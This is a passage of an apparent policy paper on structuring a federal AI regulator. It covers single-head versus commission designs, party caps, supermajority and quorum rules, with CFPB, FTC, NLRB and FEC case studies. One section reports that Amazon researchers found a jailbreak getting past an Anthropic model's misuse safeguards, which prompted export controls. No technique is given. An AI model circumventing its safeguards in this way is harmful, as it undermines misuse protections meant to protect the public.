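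The CFPB's staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures, leaving a little over 1,000. Vought's first plan would have left about 200 people, but courts blocked it. In March 2026 the bureau asked the D.C. Circuit to let it cut staff from 1,174 to 556. In June the court refused to allow the cuts right away but sent the revised plan back to the trial judge, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026).

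Dodd-Frank lets the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of depending on annual votes in Congress, which was meant to stop hostile legislators from cutting off its funding. But the director decides how much to request, so a hostile director can cut it off instead, a weakness that the bureau's designers missed. Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* reports that Vought put the bureau's needs for fiscal 2026 at about $280 million but had not asked for more money, and that he told a podcast in October 2025 that he expected to close the bureau. The administration argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings that the bureau could lawfully draw on. In September 2026, a federal judge became the third to reject the attempt to halt funding, according to Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*. Separately,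 Congress had cut the maximum that the bureau can request by about half in July 2025. A statute creating an AI agency should fix the amount and date of each payment, so that nobody has to request it.

Vought wanted legislation to make the changes last. In July 2026 he told a House panel that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*. Republicans at the hearing agreed that administrative rollbacks were not enough, as Berry (2026) reported in *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*. A future director could reverse Vought's policies as quickly as Vought had reversed Chopra's.

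Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, succeeded him (Berry (2026), *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). Brian Johnson, the nominee for the permanent job, was Kraninger's deputy and would inherit a bureau that has been largely inoperable since Trump's return (Sweet (2026), *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*). In September the Senate Banking Committee approved him by 13 votes to 11, with Democrats objecting that Johnson, a Capital One executive, was too close to the industry he would oversee. The administration said it had paused the mass layoffs so that he could decide whether to pursue them (Reuters (2026), *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*). Several hundred jobs and most of the bureau's capacity thus depend on one person's decision.

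Before *Slaughter*, a commission would at least have slowed these events, because a new President would have had to wait for terms to end or fight dismissals in court. It would also have kept Vought out, since the President could not have made him a commissioner without a Senate vote. Under present law, a President could dismiss the members he disliked, keep a friendly majority, and reach much the same result. He could also dismiss everyone. Without a quorum, the agency would bring no cases, which is close to what happened at the CFPB anyway.

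Supporters of a single head can fairly reply that sharp changes after an election are a form of accountability, since voters chose a President who had promised less regulation. That defense is weaker where an agency's leaders decline to do work that the statute requires. It is weaker still for an AI regulator, whose staff would take years to replace.

### The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic

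A case from June 2026 shows how fast officials can act when they do not have to go through a commission. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, which had exceptional hacking ability. Fable 5 came with safeguards against misuse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke on 11 June.

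The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. Just after 5 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before any export or transfer of either model, including to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

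If the danger was as serious as officials believed, this case is the best available argument for one head. The government went from a phone call to a shutdown in about a day, which a commission would have struggled to match. But the public never learned how serious the danger was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and described the jailbreak as narrow, exposing only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order.

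Without published reasons, people argued about motives. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and had labeled it a "supply chain risk". David Sacks, an adviser to the President, denied any connection. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and that the government had acted reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a fear that China would get hold of the model. Dean Ball, who had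 briefly worked for the same administration, said he could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness on national security.

The evidence does not settle which account is right. Reports that the National Security Agency had earlier pushed for controls support the security explanation, but the short deadline and missing details make the suspicion of a grudge understandable. Officials may well have had both motives.

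Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), a standard that no statute defines. According to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal carried in July, OpenAI also changed its Sol model at the government's request before release, and both companies called the government's demands excessive.

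The episode is an imperfect test of the single-head design. Lutnick signed the letter, but Bessent, the White House and the security agencies all took part in the decision, under export laws that Congress did not write with AI models in mind. A commission whose members the President could dismiss might have received the same phone call and issued the same order. But it would have had to hold a vote, and any member who doubted the evidence could have recorded those doubts.

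In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues, without relying on anyone's motives, that the company had no due process and the government was improvising, even if the controls were justified. He also points out that a proposed oversight system run by the Commerce Department would depend on Lutnick, who has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The same official could do too much one month and too little the next, which is the CFPB's problem on a shorter timescale.

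A single head is now the better default for an agency with binding powers, because a commission no longer gives much protection against a President and its seats may still go unfilled. The case for a commission is stronger if Congress worries more about companies than about Presidents and can expect the Senate to keep the seats filled. A commission is better suited to licensing than to emergencies, because testing a model takes weeks and a few more days of debate make little difference.

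A statute could also let a commission's chair suspend a model immediately, under an order that lapses after 14 days unless a majority votes to extend it and publishes its reasons. Had that rule applied in June, the commissioners would have had to vote by the 26th, four days before the controls ended. In an agency with one head, the statute could require the director to publish the evidence within the same 14 days, with sensitive details removed, or let the order expire. The developer could then take that record to a federal court, which would provide some of the scrutiny that a dissenting commissioner would have given.

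## Writing a party-balance rule

A commissioner can publish a dissent only if a President has appointed someone likely to disagree, and Congress has usually tried to ensure such appointments with a party-balance rule. The practice goes back at least to 1882, when a law against polygamy created a five-member commission for Utah with no more than three members from one party. Feinstein and Hemel (2018) noted in *Partisan Balance With Bite* that more than half of federal multimember bodies had such a rule.

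### Four forms of the rule

Most statutes only cap the number of members from any one party, so once a party reaches the cap, the other seats can go to anyone outside it. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's statute, for example, a Republican President could appoint three Republicans and two Libertarians.

The statutes rarely define party membership, so in practice it means voter registration. The main guidance comes from a dispute at the Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory body with eight seats and a limit of four per party. In 2003 and 2004, two of its Republican members re-registered as independents. President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, so six of the eight members were Republicans or had been until recently. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, approved the appointments. It concluded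 that only the other members' affiliation on the day of the new appointment counted, and that nobody had to ask whether their registration was sincere.

Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, warns in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter* that a President could use "midnight conversion" to fill all five seats of a commission with lifelong members of his own party, as long as two of them left the party before their nomination. Party registration also can't show a nominee's affiliation in states such as Virginia, which don't register voters by party.

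A definition of party membership can close most of this gap. The statute could count a person as a member of a party if, in the five years before nomination, that person registered with it, voted in its primary, worked for one of its elected officials or gave its candidates more than $1,000. Anyone who changed party in office would count toward the old party's limit until the term ended. President Nixon appointed James Quello to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as a Democrat, although Quello had given $1,100 to Nixon's reelection effort. Under this definition, he would have counted toward both parties' limits.

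Some bodies are split evenly instead. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats, no more than three for one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation or issue a rule. Party membership works as it does under a cap, but a member who belongs to one party on paper but votes with the other matters more, because that one vote can turn a three-three tie into a majority of four. Senators therefore look closely at nominees. When President Carter chose Frank Reiche, a moderate Republican, for the FEC in 1979, 21 of the 41 Republican senators voted against him.

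Congress can also have party leaders propose names. By custom, Presidents largely defer to the other party's Senate leader when they fill minority seats, as the Revolving Door Project (2023), an advocacy group, reminded President Biden. The law on the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines, formalizes this custom by asking the leaders of both parties in each chamber to recommend candidates. A list solves the problem of proving a nominee's affiliation, because the party vouches for its own nominee, and an independent gets a seat only if a leader recommends one. But the President can ignore a recommendation. A binding list would be constitutionally doubtful after *Buckley*, which barred congressional leaders from appointing enforcement officials. Taft wrote in *Myers* that Congress may set qualifications for an office as long as they don't limit the choice so much that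 Congress in effect picks the person. A binding list of one name would fail that test, and nobody knows how many names a list would need to pass.

The last form governs votes instead of seats, making a decision valid only if at least one member from outside the largest party supports it. If no such member is in office, the commission cannot act, whereas under a plain cap the majority still could. The statute therefore has to provide for these periods, or one resignation could halt the commission's work. The obvious way around the rule is to appoint an independent who reliably votes with the President's party, so this form needs the strictest definition of party membership.

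### Whether Presidents appoint real opponents

For a long time scholars doubted that party-balance rules changed anything. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Presidents of both parties had filled the other party's seats with people who belonged to that party in name only. The evidence was mostly anecdotal. The one broad study, by Stuart Nagel and Martin Lubin in 1964, compared votes at seven commissions in 1936, 1946 and 1956. Among Republican Presidents' appointees, 64% of Democrats voted more liberally than their agency's average, compared with 33% of Republicans. But Nagel and Lubin had to decide for themselves which rulings were liberal.

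In a 2007 study of the FCC, Daniel Ho used a statistical model that placed commissioners on a single scale according to who voted with whom, so he did not have to label any decision as liberal or conservative. Most commissioners appointed by a president of the other party voted like members of their own party. The most conservative commissioner was a Republican appointed by President Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Presidents Reagan, George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. But the method needs many split votes, and few agencies have them. Ho counted 172 dissents and concurrences per commissioner at the FCC, but only 12 at the FTC and six at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

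Feinstein and Hemel used campaign donations to measure ideology instead. They identified 722 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014 and found scores for 578 of them based on which candidates they had given money to. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative. They then measured the gap in scores between a President's appointees from his own party and those from the other.

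| President | Gap between own-party and other-party appointees |
|---|---|
| Carter | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 1.70 |
| Obama | 1.92 |

By the 2000s, Democrats appointed by a Republican President had nearly the same scores as those appointed by a Democrat, and the same was true of Republicans. The loophole for independents hardly mattered, because only seven of 216 appointments to the other party's seats went to independents, and most of those seven leaned toward the party whose seat they filled.

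The reason matters for predicting whether the pattern will last. Neal Devins and David Lewis argued in 2008 that opposition senators use holds and delays to make Presidents choose party loyalists. If this pressure were the main cause, the gap should have widened when the other party controlled the Senate, but Feinstein and Hemel found that it did not. They put more weight on the explanation that Presidents ran out of qualified sympathizers in the other party as conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party. Their test is weaker than it looks, though, because until November 2013, 41 senators could block a nominee by filibuster, which gave the minority party bargaining power even when it did not control the Senate.

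Feinstein and Hemel studied only the seats that Presidents filled, not those left empty. They also did not test whether mixed commissions make better decisions.

### Whether a cap is constitutional

No court has struck down a federal party cap. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the National Rifle Association's political committee argued that the FEC's cap limited the President's power to appoint. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule on that claim because nobody could tell whether the President would have chosen different people without the cap. The Ninth Circuit reached much the same conclusion in a 1999 case. The D.C. Circuit did hold that Congress could not seat two of its own officials on the FEC, even as nonvoting members, so an AI commission should not have congressional observers as members.

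The executive branch has long opposed party caps. In 1989 the Office of Legal Counsel listed them among ten kinds of provision that weaken the presidency, arguing that the Senate's consent is the only check on appointments that the Constitution allows. Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer (2015), in *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism*, objected more narrowly to caps combined with for-cause protection, because together they force a President to rely on opponents he cannot dismiss. *Slaughter* has since removed that protection at agencies with executive power, so on their reasoning caps at those agencies are now easier to defend.

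Opponents of caps draw the opposite lesson from the same line of cases. Shortly before the ruling, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that if Congress cannot limit whom the President dismisses, it cannot limit whom he picks either. Opponents can also quote Roberts's remark that Congress may not saddle a President with people he cannot work with. But a cap does not force anyone on him, since he can leave the seat empty or choose an independent.

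The Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page lists no opinion from January 2025 to early November 2026 with a title about party caps, and a lawsuit may take a long time to arrive. Sharfman and Morgan concede that almost nobody could show the injury a court requires. A company would have to prove that five Republicans treated it differently than three Republicans and two Democrats would have. The quickest test would be for a President to nominate a fourth member of his own party and see whether the Senate confirms the nominee.

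A rule that reserves seats for "the other major party" is riskier than a cap on each party's seats because it excludes independents as well as limiting the President. Delaware's constitution reserved judgeships in this way, and a federal appeals court struck the provision down in 2019. The Supreme Court threw the case out a year later because the lawyer who brought it had no standing. An AI statute should therefore cap the seats each party can hold rather than reserve seats for any party.

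### What at-will removal does to a cap

The FTC's cap is still in the law, and no President has broken it.

| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 January 2025 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| February 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 March 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| November 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission had only Democratic members because both Republicans had left, and the National Law Review described wide criticism from Congress and business. President Biden then nominated two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who took their seats in the spring of 2024. The custom of appointing members from both parties had worked, but filling the seats took about a year.

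President Trump made Ferguson chair in January 2025. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned, and after the dismissals that led to *Slaughter*, only the two Republicans remained by 18 March, as the Supreme Court recounted. Villafranco and deLorimier (2025) wrote the next day, in *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, that people were already asking whether Trump could refuse to appoint new Democrats. The cap allows him to refuse. A third Republican, Mark Meador, joined in April, and Holyoak left in November to become a federal prosecutor.

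The absence of Democratic commissioners at the FTC matters for AI policy. Days after the *Slaughter* decision, the FTC issued an AI policy statement claiming that its basic statute could override some state AI laws, while acknowledging that the statute does not expressly provide for this. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, found that the statement closely tracked the administration's AI agenda. A Democratic commissioner might well have lost the vote but could have published the legal objections the same day.

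Other commissions have also lost members, not always by dismissal. The SEC was left with three Republicans and two vacancies when Caroline Crenshaw, its last Democrat, resigned. Sharfman and Morgan attributed the vacancies to Trump's unwillingness to appoint Democrats. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, designed for five members, has operated with one for more than a year, according to Kelliher. The Election Assistance Commission had nearly every protection described above: four seats, no more than two for one party, recommendations from congressional leaders, and three votes to act. Gardenswartz (2026) reported in *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* that it lost its last three members to dismissals and resignations in July 2026.

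The FCC still has one Democrat, Anna Gomez. Democratic senators have tried to revive the custom of confirming nominees in pairs, one from each party. In April 2025 Jacky Rosen and Amy Klobuchar tied their votes for Olivia Trusty, a Republican nominee, to the progress of a Democratic one, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026). The Senate confirmed Trusty anyway. By November 2026 the President had nominated another Republican and was still leaving the other Democratic seat open, according to Law360's *Dems Vow More FCC Oversight, Want Their Seats Filled*. The custom was already weakening during Trump's first term, when the Revolving Door Project complained that the Senate was repeatedly confirming unpaired Republicans.

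Kelliher expects Presidents to resume pairing nominees from both parties when their opponents control the Senate, because the Senate can refuse a President's nominees until he also nominates some of its own candidates. Democrats take control in January 2027, so FCC nominations may soon show whether he is right. Even if he is, the President could dismiss the Democrat in a pair the day after the confirmation vote. Kelliher also thinks the courts would probably strike down a law forcing Presidents to fill minority seats promptly, if it survived a veto.

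### What a supermajority rule costs

A supermajority rule can keep minority-party members on a commission, which a party cap no longer does by itself. On a five-member commission that needs four votes to act, three allies of the President can't decide anything by themselves. If he wants the agency to act, he must seat a fourth member, and the cap requires him to choose someone from outside his party. Dismissing a stubborn minority member doesn't help him, because he loses a vote he needs.

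The Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four votes to open an investigation, so a three-three split ends the case in favor of the accused. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, calculated in 2017 that deadlocks had risen from about 3% of substantive votes in closed enforcement cases in 2006 to about 30% in 2016. Her Republican colleague Lee Goodman had told the *New York Times* in 2015 that Congress set the agency up to gridlock and that it was working as intended. He had a point, since Congress feared that one party would use campaign law against the other.

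The voting rule was the same in the two years Ravel compared, so it cannot explain the rise in deadlock by itself. The better explanation is that the members had moved further apart, as Feinstein and Hemel's scores show across the government. The more successfully a party-balance rule brings in real opponents, the more often a supermajority rule will produce deadlock. Cooperation under such a rule in the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to how an AI commission would fare now.

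Vacancies make the problem worse. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the FEC had only two members and could not enforce the law, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day*. A Senate committee advanced two nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The agency was out of action for 19 months, according to *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a press release from Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money. Confirming both nominees would give the FEC four members, and because four votes are required, each member would have a veto.

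An AI commission should not copy the FEC's four-vote rule for enforcement, because on a five-member commission two members friendly to a developer could stop an investigation. A supermajority makes more sense for decisions that relax protection. The statute could let three members order a test or open a case but require four to waive a mandatory test or exempt a developer, so that a deadlock would leave the safeguard in place. The drawback is that some harmless models would undergo unnecessary tests, and a minority member could hold up a sensible exemption in exchange for something else.

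### Party, expertise and industry ties

Unlike other kinds of balance, party balance gives a commission members with a political motive to expose the other side's mistakes. Mixed groups may also behave differently. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that federal appeals judges voted along political lines much less often when they sat on panels with judges from both parties. But agencies differ from courts, and commissioners can hear opposing arguments from lobbyists and the press even without an opponent on the commission.

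The argument against relying on party is that it does not line up well with disagreements about AI. The House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, and the export controls on Anthropic divided people who had worked for the same administration. A left-right score based on donations may not predict whether a commissioner would delay a powerful model. Party balance also does not protect against industry influence. Three Republicans and two Democrats who all came from the same two AI companies, and hoped to go back, would satisfy a rule that no party may hold more than three of five seats.

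Expertise requirements are common. Thirteen of the 23 agencies in Feinstein and Hemel's study have some qualification rule for members. At least three of the National Transportation Safety Board's five members, for example, must by law have technical standing in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has no such rule, but Presidents have mostly appointed experts to it anyway. Kelliher doubts that this habit will last, because the best candidates may not want a job in which they must endorse the White House's position. He also notes that qualification rules now face the same constitutional challenge as party caps, in disputes over appointments to the Commission of Fine Arts and the National Capital Planning Commission.

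An expertise rule for AI can also favor people from the industry. If the statute required experience training frontier models, almost everyone who qualified would have worked for a company the commission regulates. The statute should accept other expertise, such as computer security, safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power, or academic work on testing AI systems.

Rules on financial ties are the most useful of the three, and probably the safest in court when they govern what members do in office and not whom the President may pick. The FCC's statute already bars commissioners from having a financial interest in the companies they regulate. General ethics law is less clear. In March 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on officials who keep receiving stock that a former employer awarded them before they joined the government. AI companies pay many of their researchers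 with such awards. An AI statute should settle the matter by requiring members to give up unvested awards and sell their shares in any AI developer within, say, 90 days of taking office. Recusal is a poor substitute because two recusals would block a decision on a five-member body that needs four votes to act. Selling can trigger a large tax bill, but federal law lets officials defer the capital gains tax when ethics rules require them to sell.

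## Setting the quorum

The quorum sets how many members must be present to vote, and party caps and voting rules have no effect until that number is met. The choice of quorum rule matters little until seats become vacant, so a drafter should test each version against a commission with only two or three members left.

### Four ways to count

Many statutes set the quorum at a fixed number of members. FERC and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and workers, each have five seats and need three members for a quorum. Lowering that number requires a new law.

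Congress can also set the quorum at a majority of all the seats. On a five-seat body that again comes to three, but the number rises automatically if Congress adds seats. With a fixed number, Congress has to remember to change it, as it did in 1947 when it enlarged the NLRB from three seats to five and raised the quorum from two to three.

A looser rule sets the quorum at a majority of the members in office, so the quorum shrinks as seats empty. A single remaining member is then a quorum. The FTC has used this rule since 2005 and doesn't count members who recuse themselves, which is why two Republicans could run it in March 2025.

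The remaining option is to lower the quorum for a limited time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which polices dangerous household products, normally needs three of its five members for a quorum. If only three are in office, two are enough. If only two are left, they can act for six months, after which the commission has no quorum.

### When the statute sets no quorum

The leading case on statutes that don't set a quorum is the Supreme Court's *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967). The FTC had accused Flotill, a canning company, of making unlawful payments and allowances to some buyers. All five commissioners heard the arguments, but two left before the decision, and a new member who had missed the hearing declined to take part. The other three agreed on one charge and split two to one on the other. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the order on the split charge because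 it thought two of five members were too few to bind the commission.

The justices reversed. Under judge-made common law, a simple majority of a body is a quorum, and a majority of that quorum can act for the body unless a statute provides otherwise. On a five-member commission, three members can meet and two can decide. The appeals court had doubted that Congress would allow this at a commission with a party cap and long, staggered terms. Justice Brennan replied that nearly all regulatory commissions had those features, yet Congress had given them different voting rules. Some could act by a majority of the quorum, the Federal Maritime Commission needed a unanimous quorum, and several statutes did not address the question.

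A drafter who wants three votes behind every decision must therefore write that into the law, since a quorum of three guarantees only two.

*Flotill* did not settle how low an agency may set its own quorum. The FTC had chosen three by an internal rule in 1915, and nobody in the case challenged it. Agencies have since set lower quorums. When the SEC had only two members in the 1990s, they acted under the agency's own quorum rule, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 1996. The FTC also made its 2005 change on its own. *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions* (2023), a Vanderbilt University survey, found some quorum rules only in agencies' procedural regulations, because their statutes had none.

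If the members of an AI commission serve at the President's pleasure, a quorum meant to restrain them has to be in the statute. Members can lower a quorum that is only an internal rule just before it would stop them from acting, and a President who wants them to do so can dismiss anyone who objects.

### The two-member labor board

A statutory quorum can fail if the law leaves a way around it. The NLRB's statute requires a quorum of three members "at all times", but it also lets the Board delegate all its powers to a group of three or more members, and makes two members a quorum of that group. In late 2007 the Board had four members, two of them on temporary appointments that were about to end. On 20 December the four delegated the Board's full powers, effective 28 December, to Wilma Liebman, Peter Schaumber and Peter Kirsanow. Kirsanow's appointment ended on 31 December, leaving only Liebman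 and Schaumber in the group.

From New Year's Day, Liebman and Schaumber acted as a quorum of a group that had had its full membership for about three days. The Office of Legal Counsel had advised in 2003 that this would be lawful. Liebman was a Democrat and Schaumber a Republican, and with one vote each, they could issue only decisions they agreed on. They decided almost 600 cases in 27 months.

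Two members of the National Labor Relations Board ruled against New Process Steel twice in 2008, and the company argued that two members had no authority to rule. Five federal appeals courts accepted the Board's position, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it. The Supreme Court sided with the company by five votes to four in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010).

Justice Stevens conceded that the wording could bear the government's reading. But on that reading, the Board could put a third member in the group one minute before her term expired, and two people could then run the agency forever. He objected that the 2007 delegation would outlast the Board's own power to act. He thought Congress would have kept the old quorum of two if it had wanted that. On his reading, the two-member quorum for groups still let a group finish a case when one of its three members was disqualified. The Board's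 past practice also counted against the government's reading, because the Board issued no decisions when it fell to two members for about two months in 1993 and 1994, and for one month in 2001 and 2002.

Justice Kennedy's dissent relied on another clause, which says that a vacancy does not impair the remaining members' right to use the Board's powers. He also thought Congress could not have wanted the Board to stop work for over two years. Both points have force, but Stevens read the vacancy clause as applying only while the Board had a quorum. Many statutes contain similar wording, and in *Flotill* the Court had likewise declined to treat the FTC's version as a quorum rule. Drafters therefore can't count on such a clause to let a commission act once it falls below its quorum.

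The ruling put all the two-member decisions in doubt. Many of the parties had already complied or settled, but about a hundred cases were still in court, and the Board had to reconsider them. A quorum defect is more dangerous to an agency than an invalid removal clause. Under *Collins*, a challenger must show that the removal clause caused harm, whereas New Process Steel won simply because only two members had decided its cases. An AI developer could make the same argument if a commission without a quorum refused it a license.

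Congress can prevent this kind of dispute with two sentences in the statute, one setting how many members a delegated group must keep and the other saying whether a vacancy is treated differently from a recusal. The Court did not disturb the powers that the Board had delegated to its general counsel and regional directors, so delegating to staff is a safer way to prepare for the loss of a quorum.

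### Recent lapses

Expired terms and slow confirmations used to cause most lapses. Since January 2025, dismissals have usually started them.

| Body | Quorum | Lapse | Cause | What waited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2 of 3 | January 2017 to March 2022 | Terms ended without successors | About 3,800 appeals | Senate confirmed new members |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 3 of 5 | January to October 2025 | Two dismissals | Changes to policy guidance | Senate confirmed a third member |
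| NLRB | 3 of 5 | January 2025 to January 2026 | One dismissal, with two seats already empty | More than 500 cases | Senate confirmed two members |
| CPSC | 3 of 5, with exceptions | August 2025 to September 2026 | Three dismissals, then a resignation | Commission votes; recalls continued | Two new members took office |
| FEC | 4 of 6 | From May 2025 | One dismissal and two resignations | 307 enforcement cases by October 2026 | Senate vote on two nominees expected on 7 December 2026 |

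The merit board's lapse was the longest, and for the last three years of it the board had no members. Civil servants who appealed a ruling by one of its judges had to wait until new members took office. The board lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025, after the President dismissed Cathy Harris, and regained it that October.

At the NLRB, the dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox left two members, and the end of the chairman's term in August 2025 left one. Without a quorum, the Board could not perform its main functions, resolving objections to union elections and deciding unfair labor practice cases, according to the law firm Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength*. The Senate confirmed two Republicans on 18 December, but they did not take office until 7 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026). The Economic Policy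 Institute's *After a year without a quorum* puts the gap at 345 days. *Quorum to Be Restored at National Labor Relations Board*, a note from the law firm NT Lakis, put the backlog at more than 500 cases. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican and gave the only Democrat a second term, so four of the five seats are now filled.

The CPSC's statute gave it a six-month grace period that it barely used. President Trump dismissed its three Democrats in May 2025, the same month they had voted to keep officials of the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting team, out of the building. The two remaining members could still act under the grace period, but one left in August. One new commissioner took office on 19 August 2026 and another on 8 September. The CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced the return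 of a quorum only after the second arrived. The grace period did not cover the three weeks between their arrivals, because it applies only when membership falls to two, and the CPSC had risen to two from one. The dismissed commissioners' lawsuit ended on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, needs three of its five members for a quorum. It fell to one in January 2025, when the President dismissed three Democrats. The board has no power over companies, so the loss of its quorum didn't delay any permits. But the European Commission had cited its oversight as one reason to let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Losing a quorum at an AI testing institute could cause a similar problem if other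 governments relied on its work.

### How often a commission can act

If each seat on a five-member commission is filled 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of having exactly three members is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%, and the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. With a quorum of three, the commission can therefore act about 94% of the time and would lack a quorum for about four months in six years.

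If the President never fills the two seats that the party cap keeps from his own party, the commission has a quorum only when all three remaining seats are filled. The chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%, so the commission would lack a quorum for about 35 months in six years.

If the quorum is a majority of the members in office, but never fewer than two, two of those three seats are enough. The chance of having at least two is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%. The commission can then keep operating, but with only one party in control.

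| Quorum rule | Time able to act, all five seats in use | Time able to act, two seats always empty |
|---|---|---|
| Four members | 74% | 0% |
| Three members | 94% | 51% |
| Majority in office, at least two | 99% | 90% |
| Majority in office, no minimum | Almost 100% | 99% |

The assumption of independence makes these figures too optimistic. Presidents dismiss members in groups, and the Senate now confirms them in groups. The August vote on the labor board covered more than 70 nominees at once (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*). If all five seats always emptied and filled together, the commission would have a quorum only 80% of the time under any of these rules.

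Recusals make it even harder for a shrunken commission to reach a quorum. If three members remain and each is independently recused from one case in ten, all three will be able to sit together in only 73% of cases. Members of an AI commission who come from the industry could easily be recused that often. A statute can let two members decide a case when the third is disqualified, as the labor board's statute does for its three-member groups.

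### Six years of an invented commission

The calculation gives long-run averages, but a single commission's experience can differ from them. For example, an AI commission might have five seats, staggered five-year terms and a limit of three members from any one party. Its members leave when their terms end. A President from Party A sets it up, and a President from Party B takes office after four years.

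| Months | What happens | Members in office |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | The commission opens with three members from Party A and two from Party B | 5 |
| 13–20 | A Party A member's term ends, and the successor takes eight months to arrive | 4 |
| 21–24 | The successor serves | 5 |
| 25–36 | A Party B member's term ends, and the President nominates nobody | 4 |
| 37–42 | Another Party A term ends, and the successor takes six months | 3 |
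| 43–48 | The successor serves | 4 |
| 49–51 | The last Party B member's term ends as the new President takes office | 3 |
| 52–60 | The new President dismisses the chair | 2 |
| 61–63 | Another Party A term ends | 1 |
| 64–72 | The Senate confirms two members from Party B | 3 |

Nothing in this story is unusual by recent standards. The next table shows how many months the commission could not act, and how many months it could act with only Party A members in office.

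| Quorum rule | Months without a quorum | Months of one-party decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four members | 30 | 0 |
| Three members | 12 | 3 |
| Three, or two for six months after a fall to two | 6 | 9 |
| Majority in office, at least two | 3 | 12 |
| Majority in office, no minimum | 0 | 15 |

Lowering the quorum from four to three avoids 18 months of paralysis but allows three months of one-party decisions. Below three, each additional month of activity is one in which a single party decides alone. Different events would change these numbers, and the rules would be nearly equivalent if the President filled every seat promptly. But the pattern is likely to recur, because the seats that stay empty longest tend to be those of the party opposing the President.

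With no minimum quorum, a single member appointed by the previous President would run the commission in months 61 to 63. The new President could dismiss that member too, leaving the commission unable to act under any quorum rule.

### What a quorum gives the Senate

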